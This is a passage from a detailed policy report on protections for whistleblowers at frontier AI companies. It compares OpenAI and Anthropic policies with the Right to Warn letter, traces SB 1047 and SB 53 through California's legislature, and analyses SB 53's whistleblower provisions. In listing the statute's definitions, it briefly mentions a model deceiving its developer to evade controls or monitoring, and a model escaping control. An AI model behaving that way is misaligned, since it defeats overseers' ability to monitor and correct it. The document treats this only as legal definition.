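| No ban on criticism about risk, and no threat to vested benefits | **Partly met.** It dropped non-disparagement terms, except mutual ones, and promised not to cancel vested equity. It has not ruled out exclusion from tender offers. | **Partly met.** It removed non-disparagement terms from standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. | **Cannot be checked.** No published policy. |
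| Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation | **Partly met.** The Integrity Line is anonymous, but Compliance decides what reaches the board, and the line does not lead to regulators or an independent organisation. | **Partly met.** Anonymous reports go to an executive and cover only the Responsible Scaling Policy. | **Cannot be checked.** No published policy. |
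| Culture of open criticism, including in public, with trade secrets protected | **Partly met.** Staff may raise any safety concern internally and go to the authorities. Unauthorised disclosure to third parties remains misconduct, whether or not it reveals a trade secret. | **Cannot be checked.** The published policy covers one subject. Anthropic has hired two of the letter's signatories, which is weak evidence of tolerance. | **Cannot be checked.** Nanda's case is the main public evidence. |
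| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes fail | **Not met.** Leaks to the media are misconduct, and the only exceptions are those the law requires. | **Cannot be checked.** It told the Future of Life Institute that its policy protects external reporting, but the full text is not public. | **Cannot be checked.** No published policy. |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The signatories wanted companies to give up the power to punish critics, and OpenAI has kept its power to exclude them from tender offers despite several chances to give it up. Its supporters might still say that it has met the first demand, because it has never been known to exclude a critic. The third demand is the hardest to judge, because it is hard to tell from a written policy whether a company uses informal pressure.

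### How much went beyond the law

Sceptics have a good case that OpenAI mostly promised to do what it already had to do. Rule 21F-17(a) already barred it from obstructing reports to the SEC, and section 1102.5 already protected employees who reported violations. The EU appendix follows European law, and OpenAI rewrote its policy a few months after California enacted SB 53, which the new text cites. It is also harder to believe that the new policies reflect a change of view because, according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

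OpenAI made a real concession when it withdrew the non-disparagement clauses, since whistleblower statutes seldom protect criticism in the press. Its promise to protect people who report dangers that break no law also goes well beyond section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, and it extends to contractors, whom that section does not cover.

This last promise may not be enforceable. AIWI explains that a company policy does not create legal rights unless it does so explicitly, and that the at-will terms in American technology contracts usually leave management free to dismiss people. It found no binding language in OpenAI's policy. The only parts a court would certainly enforce are those that repeat the law, so any protection beyond that depends largely on OpenAI's goodwill. If the company fired the bioweapon tester for objecting to a lawful release, it would be breaking its promise, but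 she might have no grounds to sue.

OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally, which could be bad advice for some of them. AIWI cites the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, which held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who has reported only inside her company. If an employee found that OpenAI had misled its investors, told Compliance and lost her job before contacting the SEC, she would have no claim under that Act. In California she could still rely on section 1102.5.

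AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally. But most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, including 75% of those whose SEC cases succeeded in 2021, so the figure is weaker evidence of the risk of reporting internally than it seems. It still supports AIWI's recommendation to see a lawyer before using the Integrity Line.

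The strongest argument for the policy is that it is public. In early 2024, a departing employee had to keep the terms of her exit agreement secret. Two years later, an employee who thinks OpenAI has punished her for raising a safety concern can show a journalist or a senator the promise she believes it broke. This is useful only if the company minds the embarrassment. The contract changes of 2024 probably did more for employees than the thirteen-page policy of 2026, because they removed a threat that OpenAI could carry out by itself. OpenAI could make the 2026 promise about as valuable by writing it into employment contracts, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

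## From SB 1047 to SB 53: how the demands reached California law, 2024 to 2025

California's law had changed by the time OpenAI rewrote its whistleblowing policy in January 2026. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which lets some employees of frontier AI developers report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. The Right to Warn signatories had complained about that gap almost sixteen months earlier, but Scott Wiener, the state senator from San Francisco who wrote SB 53, had proposed protections for AI whistleblowers even before their letter existed.

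### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill mainly addressed the safety of the models themselves. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the later bill, SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write safety protocols and be able to shut the whole system down. The developer would also have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

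Whistleblower protection was a small part of SB 1047. Employees could have reported a developer's noncompliance to California's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, an investigation of how SB 53 changed, reports that the bill would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members. They could have reported any risk of serious harm before the harm happened.

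Wiener's first draft already had a whistleblower section, so neither the letter nor the SEC complaint can have given him the idea. They may have affected the final wording, since legislators went on amending the bill until late August. Two of the letter's signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote publicly that August in support of the bill and criticised OpenAI for opposing it, but this is not evidence that they shaped its text.

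Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after lobbying by 165 opponents on the industry side. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation based on better evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

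None of these objections concerned whistleblowers, so Wiener could propose whistleblower protections again without contradicting anything Newsom had said. Newsom's silence doesn't prove that he liked the whistleblower section, because he had no need to address every part of a bill he was rejecting.

### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) shows that by early March the bill had two main parts: a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and a new chapter of the Labor Code on AI whistleblowers, whose protections had been a minor provision of the 2024 bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) calls SB 53 a "slimmed down" version of that earlier bill, which Newsom had vetoed.

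The bill met little resistance in this form. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records no opposition received in time for the hearing. The committee approved the bill 13–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 in May.

The April text protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. It also protected employees who reported that the company had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. Developers would have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

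In June the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto published its report on frontier AI policy. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They observed that whistleblower laws in many sectors focus on violations of the law, but a company could create a serious risk by ignoring its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps limited to those made in good faith. They favoured covering contractors and third parties as well as employees.

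Wiener then rebuilt SB 53 around the report's recommendations. The new version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed for a hearing on 16 July, required large developers to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents. Whistleblower protection was no longer the centre of the bill, but it had become broader:

- Employees could now take their concerns to anyone with authority over them, as well as to the Attorney General, federal authorities and colleagues able to investigate.
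- They could report a breach of any of the new transparency duties.
- Outside organisations that helped a developer assess catastrophic risks could report too, as could their staff.
- Developers could not use contracts to prevent protected reports.

The last change fixed a weakness in the bill. The April version forbade any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stopped employees from reporting. That phrase came from section 1102.5 and may not cover an individual NDA. The July text added the word "contract" and separately forbade contracts that prevented disclosures already protected under section 1102.5. A developer could no longer avoid the ban by arguing that an agreement with one employee was not a policy. The word "contract" was still in the bill when Newsom signed it.

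### The narrowing of September 2025

The legislature amended SB 53 again on 2 and 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The table shows how much the whistleblower text had changed by then.

| Version | Contractors | Employees who could report a danger | Danger they could report | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Covered | All, plus advisers and board members | Any risk of serious harm | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
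| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | Covered | All | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Covered, along with outside risk assessors and their staff | All | Same figures | The same, plus anyone with authority over the employee |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, later signed | Not covered | Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people, or over $1 billion | The same as in July, except that a colleague must also be a covered employee |

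In July the bill protected both employees and contractors who reported a danger to the Attorney General, for example after finding that a new model could help with biological weapons, but in September it protected only employees. The Assembly committee noted that outside red-teamers and auditors had lost their protection. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change may have excluded many people.

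The September text lowered the threshold to 50 people but narrowed the danger provision in two ways. The July bill covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would include helping human hackers shut down a group of hospitals. The September version covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it would probably exclude a model working under the hackers' direction. The July bill also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law requires a single incident. If a model helped many unconnected criminals kill a few people each, its developer's staff might be unable to rely on the danger provision, however many people died in total. LawAI criticises both limits and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

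Though narrower in other respects, the September text extended the whistleblower protections to more companies. In July the Assembly committee had agreed with Wiener to exempt companies with revenues of $100 million or less from the whole bill. The final version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but applied it only to the heavier duties, so the whistleblower protections cover every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

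The law protects covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition is something that may happen in the future. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that the law mostly protects warnings only after someone has suffered harm. It bases this on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which in most cases does require injury or death, but the law uses that term to decide which employees it covers, not what they may report. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether employees could report before the harm occurred, he correctly said he thought it would be "before or after".

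Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing contractors. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the changes, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees but no correspondence with Wiener or his staff, which the law allowed it to withhold.

The best explanation on record comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if insiders revealed proprietary information, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. As a sponsor, he was in a good position to know, but he was also defending a compromise he had accepted. Wiener's spokesman confirmed that the senator had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group representing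 AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but neither fact shows who asked for the change.

The governor's office may also have asked for contractors to be removed, although that is only a guess. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so Wiener had good reason to accept any changes the governor's staff wanted. If the office did ask for this, it was going against the advice of the experts Newsom had chosen.

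The whistleblower text was one of many things Wiener gave up that month. He also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, had described this pattern a year earlier at the US Senate hearing where Saunders also testified. In his experience, technology lobbyists in Sacramento could make well-intentioned wording "meaningless" at the last moment. SB 53 still protects some reports that no earlier California statute clearly covered, so "meaningless" would be too harsh a description of it.

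### Supporters and opponents

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and many AI safety groups. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters. In its letter, the company praised the "clear whistleblower protections", among other things, and argued that a legal transparency requirement would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back their safety programmes.

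Some early supporters were unhappy with the final text. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition threatened accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections and was disappointed by how few people and threats the law covered.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They still objected to the whistleblower section after he removed contractors from it.

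These three groups argued that SB 53 rewrote California's "already robust" whistleblower law for a single industry. They wrote that existing law already protected people who reported legal violations or unsafe working conditions, and that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected reports of substantial dangers to public health. This describes the law poorly, because Sarbanes-Oxley covers fraud and securities violations, and section 1102.5 covers only reports of illegal conduct. A whistleblower law for one industry is also normal, since Congress has written most of its own that way.

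The trade groups had a better argument about vagueness. Researchers may sincerely disagree about whether an experiment creates a "specific and substantial danger", and neither they nor their employers can be sure how a court would decide. LawAI also worries about uncertainty, but for the opposite reason, which is that employees may keep quiet if they can't tell whether a danger meets the threshold. The trade groups wanted a clearer standard. If that meant protecting only reports of legal violations, it would have removed the uncertainty, but also the new protection for employees who report dangers that break no law.

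LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. The bill lost its unanimous support in the Senate even as its whistleblower section became weaker, probably because the bill now imposed many more duties on AI companies.

### Evidence that the 2024 events influenced the law

In the official record, legislators mostly credit the expert report. The legislature's findings at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the report and testimony from its own hearings. They call whistleblower protections a key way to increase transparency, but do not mention the Right to Warn letter, the SEC complaint or OpenAI's contracts. In his July statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener also presented the bill as following from the report. Neither the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis nor the Assembly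 privacy committee's September analysis mentions the letter or the complaint.

This omission is only moderately strong evidence against a link. Committee staff write these analyses to explain what a bill does, and they seldom try to trace a senator's ideas to their source. The privacy committee also left the merits of the whistleblower section to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so it had less reason to discuss the events of 2024.

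People connected with the letter do appear in the September analysis, but for other reasons. The committee cited *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, in a footnote on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. Its description of AI's risks relied heavily on an international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the letter. The list of supporters includes the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. This is documentary evidence that an organiser of the letter backed SB 53 through his organisation, but there is none that he influenced the bill's wording.

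The strongest evidence of a connection is a letter that the bill's three sponsors and other groups sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring of 2025, making almost the same argument as the Right to Warn letter. They wrote that AI researchers would probably be the first to know about a dangerous product, "but company contracts may prevent them from reporting concerns". They complained of broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and said dangerous behaviour at an AI company might not be illegal, so the law might not protect employees who reported it.

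The sponsors did not say which agreements they had in mind. They mentioned OpenAI only as one of several companies that already had an internal reporting process, and did not bring up its exit agreements. But OpenAI was by far the best-known example of an AI company using non-disparagement terms, and Bullock and Arnold believe that the controversy helped to persuade lawmakers. About three months after the sponsors complained about contracts, the bill was amended to forbid developers from using contracts to block protected reports. The revelations of May 2024 probably helped to cause that amendment, though doubts about the wording of section 1102.5 would have been reason enough on their own.

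The case that the letter itself influenced SB 53 is weaker. It may well have helped whistleblower protections grow from a small part of SB 1047 to half of SB 53, since by 2025 legislators had heard from people who said they needed them. But Wiener also had a simpler reason to emphasise those protections. He had just lost a fight over safety mandates, and the governor had not criticised the old bill's whistleblower text. The letter came before SB 53 and made similar arguments, but on present evidence its influence is plausible but undocumented.

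The differences between the letter and the law also count against a close connection. SB 53 does not provide for reports to an independent organisation or to the public, both of which the signatories had wanted. The San Francisco Public Press adds that the law does not specifically address companies taking back equity, the threat that had caused the scandal. A bill drafted mainly in response to OpenAI's exit agreements would probably have begun with that threat.

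The only evidence that the SEC complaint influenced SB 53 is that the complaint came first. Its best-documented allegation concerned the waiver of financial awards, which SB 53 does not offer. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts resembles the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), but any lawyer who noticed the weakness in section 1102.5 could have thought of the ban independently.

Much of SB 53's text has other explanations. SB 1047, also by Wiener, already protected reports about risk. The whistleblower chapter existed in March, three months before the expert report was published, so the report cannot explain its origin, though it helps to explain why the July version was broader. Legislators also had older laws to copy. Workers in aviation, the motor industry and the railways could already report safety hazards that broke no rule, and California protected employees and patients who reported unsafe medical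 care. However, Wiener may not have used these models, since he said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about lawful but unsafe practices.

Wiener would probably have proposed whistleblower protections in 2025 even if OpenAI had never threatened anyone's equity and nobody had written the letter, because he had already proposed them in February 2024. The explicit ban on restrictive contracts is the part most likely to have been missing.

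## What SB 53's whistleblower provisions require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. Most of the Act is about transparency, and employees may also report breaches of the transparency duties, so a whistleblower needs to know both parts. The provisions appear unchanged since Newsom signed them. In mid-2026, Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* listed no amendment to the definitions, and FindLaw, another legal database, had the original text on what employees may report.

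### The companies, employees and dangers the law covers

A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. All frontier developers must not retaliate against whistleblowers, but only large ones must give them an anonymous channel.

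In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The true list is probably longer, because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. The law applies to companies that qualify even if outsiders can't confirm that they do. In its letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, Anthropic counted itself among the developers SB 53 would govern.

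Most of the new rights belong only to a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
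- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI points out that a court could treat a large share of a company's staff as covered, because anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that an intruder will steal model weights and cause a financial loss. A court could also limit the term to the safety team, or to the few members who work on catastrophic risks. The text gives some support to the broader reading. Developers must report unauthorised access to the state only if it caused death or bodily injury, but in the Labor Code the legislature also included property damage, which brings in more employees.

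A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
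- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer qualifies because of its largest model, but the danger can come from a smaller one, since the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

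Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property. This limits what counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so that nobody can call a model catastrophic because it might crash a company's share price. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly takes it as a limit on what a whistleblower can sue to recover. The section leaves open whether an employee can recover equity that she lost for speaking up.

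### Contracts, retaliation and permitted recipients

Section 1107.1(a) prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency part of SB 53.

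Because the ban covers enforcing a contract as well as signing one, it should also help someone who signed a sweeping NDA years earlier. A second ban, in section 1107.1(b), applies to contracts that prevent disclosures section 1102.5 already protects, such as a covered employee's report of tax fraud. It forbids developers only to "enter into" such contracts, so people with older ones may have to rely on judges' general reluctance to enforce NDAs against whistleblowers.

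The ban on retaliation is badly drafted. Read literally, it only stops a developer from adopting a policy or contract that "retaliates against a covered employee", so managers could still fire her in retaliation if no policy or contract was involved. Legislators can't have meant this. Wiener told the Assembly committee that the bill prohibited developers from retaliating, later subsections cover actions against individual employees, and courts must interpret the Act liberally. A company's lawyers might argue for the literal reading, but they would probably lose.

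The word "prevents" in SB 53 could cause more trouble because it is narrower than "impede", the word in the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a). A contract can discourage a report without preventing it. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement banned disparagement for life but let people give information to state and federal agencies, so it might well have complied with SB 53. But a clause that took away an employee's equity *because* she had gone to the attorney general would punish a protected disclosure, and a court would probably treat it as retaliation even though the Act does not mention equity.

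A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She does not have to report it within the company first.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. It almost certainly means California's, since the Act also requires the attorney general to report to the state legislature every year, and the U.S. Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. Her doubt about whether a member of Congress is a federal authority is more serious, because the Act does not define the term. LawAI shares this doubt. Until a court decides, an employee who wants to write to a senator would be safer writing to the attorney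 general.

Section 1107.1 may give more protection to employees who reveal trade secrets than the older section 1102.5 does, because the legislature did not repeat the exception that denies them protection. An evaluator whose evidence is full of secret test methods should therefore be better protected when she reports a catastrophic danger than when she reports an ordinary crime.

### Notice to staff and the anonymous process

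Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. It can post a notice in each workplace, give new covered employees the same information, and periodically remind those who work remotely. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. The statute requires only one of these methods, and only for covered employees, although *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a guide for employers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes both as compulsory and extends them to all employees.

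Sending the notice to everyone might still be simplest for a company. If it sends the notice only to covered employees, it has to decide who they are. An employee who signs for that notice then has good evidence that the company considered her covered, which a poster on the wall would not give her.

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency duties. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused.

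These rules override parts of the companies' own policies. OpenAI's January 2026 policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern and lets the Compliance team decide which concerns go further. If a covered employee uses the statutory process to report a catastrophic danger, OpenAI must send her monthly updates and share her disclosure with its directors, even if Compliance considers the matter closed.

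The weak point is anonymity. LawAI notes that the Act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and that identifying them is easier if only covered employees can use the channel, because there are fewer people to suspect. The Act also does not define a "reasonable" process, so the company's own lawyers could run it.

The standard for protection from retaliation is also stricter than the standard for using the channel. An employee who sincerely believes there is a danger may use the channel even if her belief is unreasonable. But if the company then works out who she is and fires her, she has no claim under section 1107.1(a), which requires reasonable cause. LawAI treats this as an inconsistency, and it seems unwise to invite people to report under one standard and protect them under a stricter one.

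### What an employee can win in court

An employee who sues must show that her protected activity was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, though it need not be the main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. If she reports a danger in March and loses her job in a round of layoffs in May, layoff criteria that managers wrote in February would help the company much more than criteria they wrote in April.

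Section 1102.5 claims already worked this way, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to California employment law. But Section 1107.1 does not repeat the 90-day presumption of retaliation found elsewhere in the Labor Code.

She can also ask a superior court for an injunction while her case is pending. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. If her equity is still vesting, a temporary order that keeps her employed might be worth more than anything she won after a lawsuit lasting years.

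The court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Other remedies are uncertain because the Act does not mention damages, back pay or permanent reinstatement, and Luskin expects this omission to cause further litigation. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees may seek damages, and LawAI agrees. They are probably right, because the Act adds its remedies to those available under other state laws, and it would be strange to reverse the burden of proof in lawsuits that could not compensate anyone. Luskin also points to the judge-made public policy exception to at-will employment. A covered employee who loses her job for a protected warning can now cite SB 53 as the policy.

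Two penalties may not apply to retaliation, although they appear to. Greenberg Traurig mentions the maximum of $1 million per violation alongside employees' right to sue, but only the attorney general can seek that penalty, and only from a large developer that breaks certain transparency duties, which do not include the ban on retaliation. LawAI criticises the $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5 as far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million, but that penalty is for violations "of this section". A developer that fires a safety evaluator for reporting a danger that breaks no law violates section 1107.1 instead, so she may not be entitled even to the $10,000.

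The legislature also left unclear which public body should enforce the whistleblower provisions, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) warned before the final vote. In practice, employees will probably have to enforce them themselves. Luskin adds that the Act sets no time limit of its own for bringing a claim and still permits arbitration agreements, so some disputes may end in a private hearing.

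### Which rights belong to every employee

Commentators disagree about which employees the provisions protect. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, treats the protections as covering employees of frontier developers generally. Greenberg Traurig first refers to staff in safety roles but later describes several of the rights as belonging to "employees". LawAI interprets the law as letting all employees report violations of SB 53, but letting only covered employees report catastrophic dangers that don't involve a violation of law.

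The text supports LawAI's reading. Every right in section 1107.1 belongs to a "covered employee". Subdivision (j) preserves section 1102.5, and expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of SB 53. Luskin finds this provision unclear, but it makes sense alongside the general law in section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports a violation of a state statute, including SB 53.

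| Right | Covered employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Section 1107.1 | None under these sections |
| Report a breach of SB 53 | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| Report a breach of another law | Section 1102.5, and new contracts may not prevent it | Section 1102.5 |
| Receive notice of their rights under SB 53 | Yes | Only if the company chooses |
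| Use a large developer's anonymous process | Yes | Only if the company allows it |

In one of CEB's examples, an engineer notices that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload the transformers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. CEB concludes that SB 53 protects her when she reports this internally. But the danger provision applies only if she is a covered employee and the model is helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or evading control. A model that runs a grid badly under its operators' supervision is doing none of these, so the provision would probably not apply to her report, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

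Section 1102.5 covers more than it used to because SB 53 created new duties for companies. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Any employee can report a suspected breach of these duties. LawAI considers this the first legal protection for employees who want to correct a company's public statements about its safety framework, although they can make the correction only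 to officials or inside the company.

### Three reports of the same danger

Suppose the company in LawAI's bioweapon example is a large frontier developer in San Francisco that decides in 2026 to release the model despite its test results. No law forbids the release.

Suppose a safety evaluator calls the attorney general because her test results give her reasonable cause to believe that a model could provide expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that a single attack could kill more than 50 people. She is a covered employee because her job includes assessing the risk of such an incident, and the attorney general is a permitted recipient. Section 1107.1 therefore protects her even if the company has broken no law. Section 1102.5 did not offer that protection in 2024.

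The company would probably argue that the model only repeats what anyone can find in textbooks, or that its safeguards make the danger immaterial. Her case would be strong if her tests had compared people using the model with people using ordinary search, or had shown how easily users got past the safeguards. It would be much weaker if she had only read a few alarming answers.

Suppose a product engineer who builds the model's customer app sees the same results on an internal message board and also calls the attorney general. Section 1107.1 does not protect her, because assessing or managing this risk is not part of her job. Section 1102.5 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating a law or regulation.

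She should therefore read the company's frontier AI framework before she calls. If the company promised in it to withhold a model with these results until it adds certain safeguards, and it is releasing the model without them, she can report a violation of SB 53. If the framework leaves the decision to executives, she probably can't. Her protection thus depends on a document her employer wrote, and engineers at a company with a vaguer framework have less to report. She might do better to take her worry to the evaluator, who can make a protected disclosure about it. But if the company punished her for raising it with a colleague, it would not obviously be breaking either section unless she had a violation to report.

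In the last case the evaluator herself tells a journalist or an outside safety organisation. Neither is a permitted recipient under section 1107.1 or 1102.5. SB 53 does not stop the company from dismissing her or enforcing her NDA, even if the danger is real and she has described it accurately.

Reporting to the attorney general first would help her only a little. The company still could not punish her for that report, but it could say that it fired her for the leak, which would be fairly easy to prove if it had fired other people for leaking. Nothing in the Act allows her to go to the press after a certain number of months without an answer.

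### What happens after a report

A covered employee may make these reports through the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, which also takes reports unrelated to AI. The attorney general has to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The legislature did not create a new office to receive the reports. LawAI had recommended a hotline or office dedicated to AI disclosures, partly so that officials would handle sensitive information securely.

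Luskin and LawAI both complain that external reports lack a guarantee of confidentiality. That is largely true, although the Assembly committee's analysis notes that existing law requires officials to keep information from a hotline call confidential during their initial review, including the names of the caller and her employer. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

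After the initial review, the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the risk to the employee.

The evaluator's report might also reach nobody with the power to stop the release, so the Act protects her from her employer more clearly than it protects the public from the model. LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. A governor who learns about the danger could put pressure on the company but could not necessarily order it to do anything.

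The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened its own reporting portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents there, and developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The page lists no channel for covered employees' warnings. Section 1102.5 should protect an employee who used the portal to report a violation of SB 53, because she would be reporting it to a government agency. Section 1107.1 would not protect her if she used it to report a danger that broke no law, because the office is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. An employee could easily assume otherwise, since the portal looks like the natural place to report a dangerous model.

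From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on covered employees' disclosures. The information must be anonymous and aggregated, and exclude anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or an employee's confidentiality. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may be able to publish little more than the number of disclosures. The report need not include disclosures by people who were not covered employees and relied on section 1102.5, so a low number would not prove that few people had raised concerns.

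Resources are another worry. The Senate analysis reports that the state's Department of Justice, which runs the hotline, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its duties under the bill. The department told legislators that it could not carry out those duties without new money. The estimate also covered enforcing the transparency duties, so only part of the money would pay for people to read whistleblowers' reports.

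### The law and the letter's four demands

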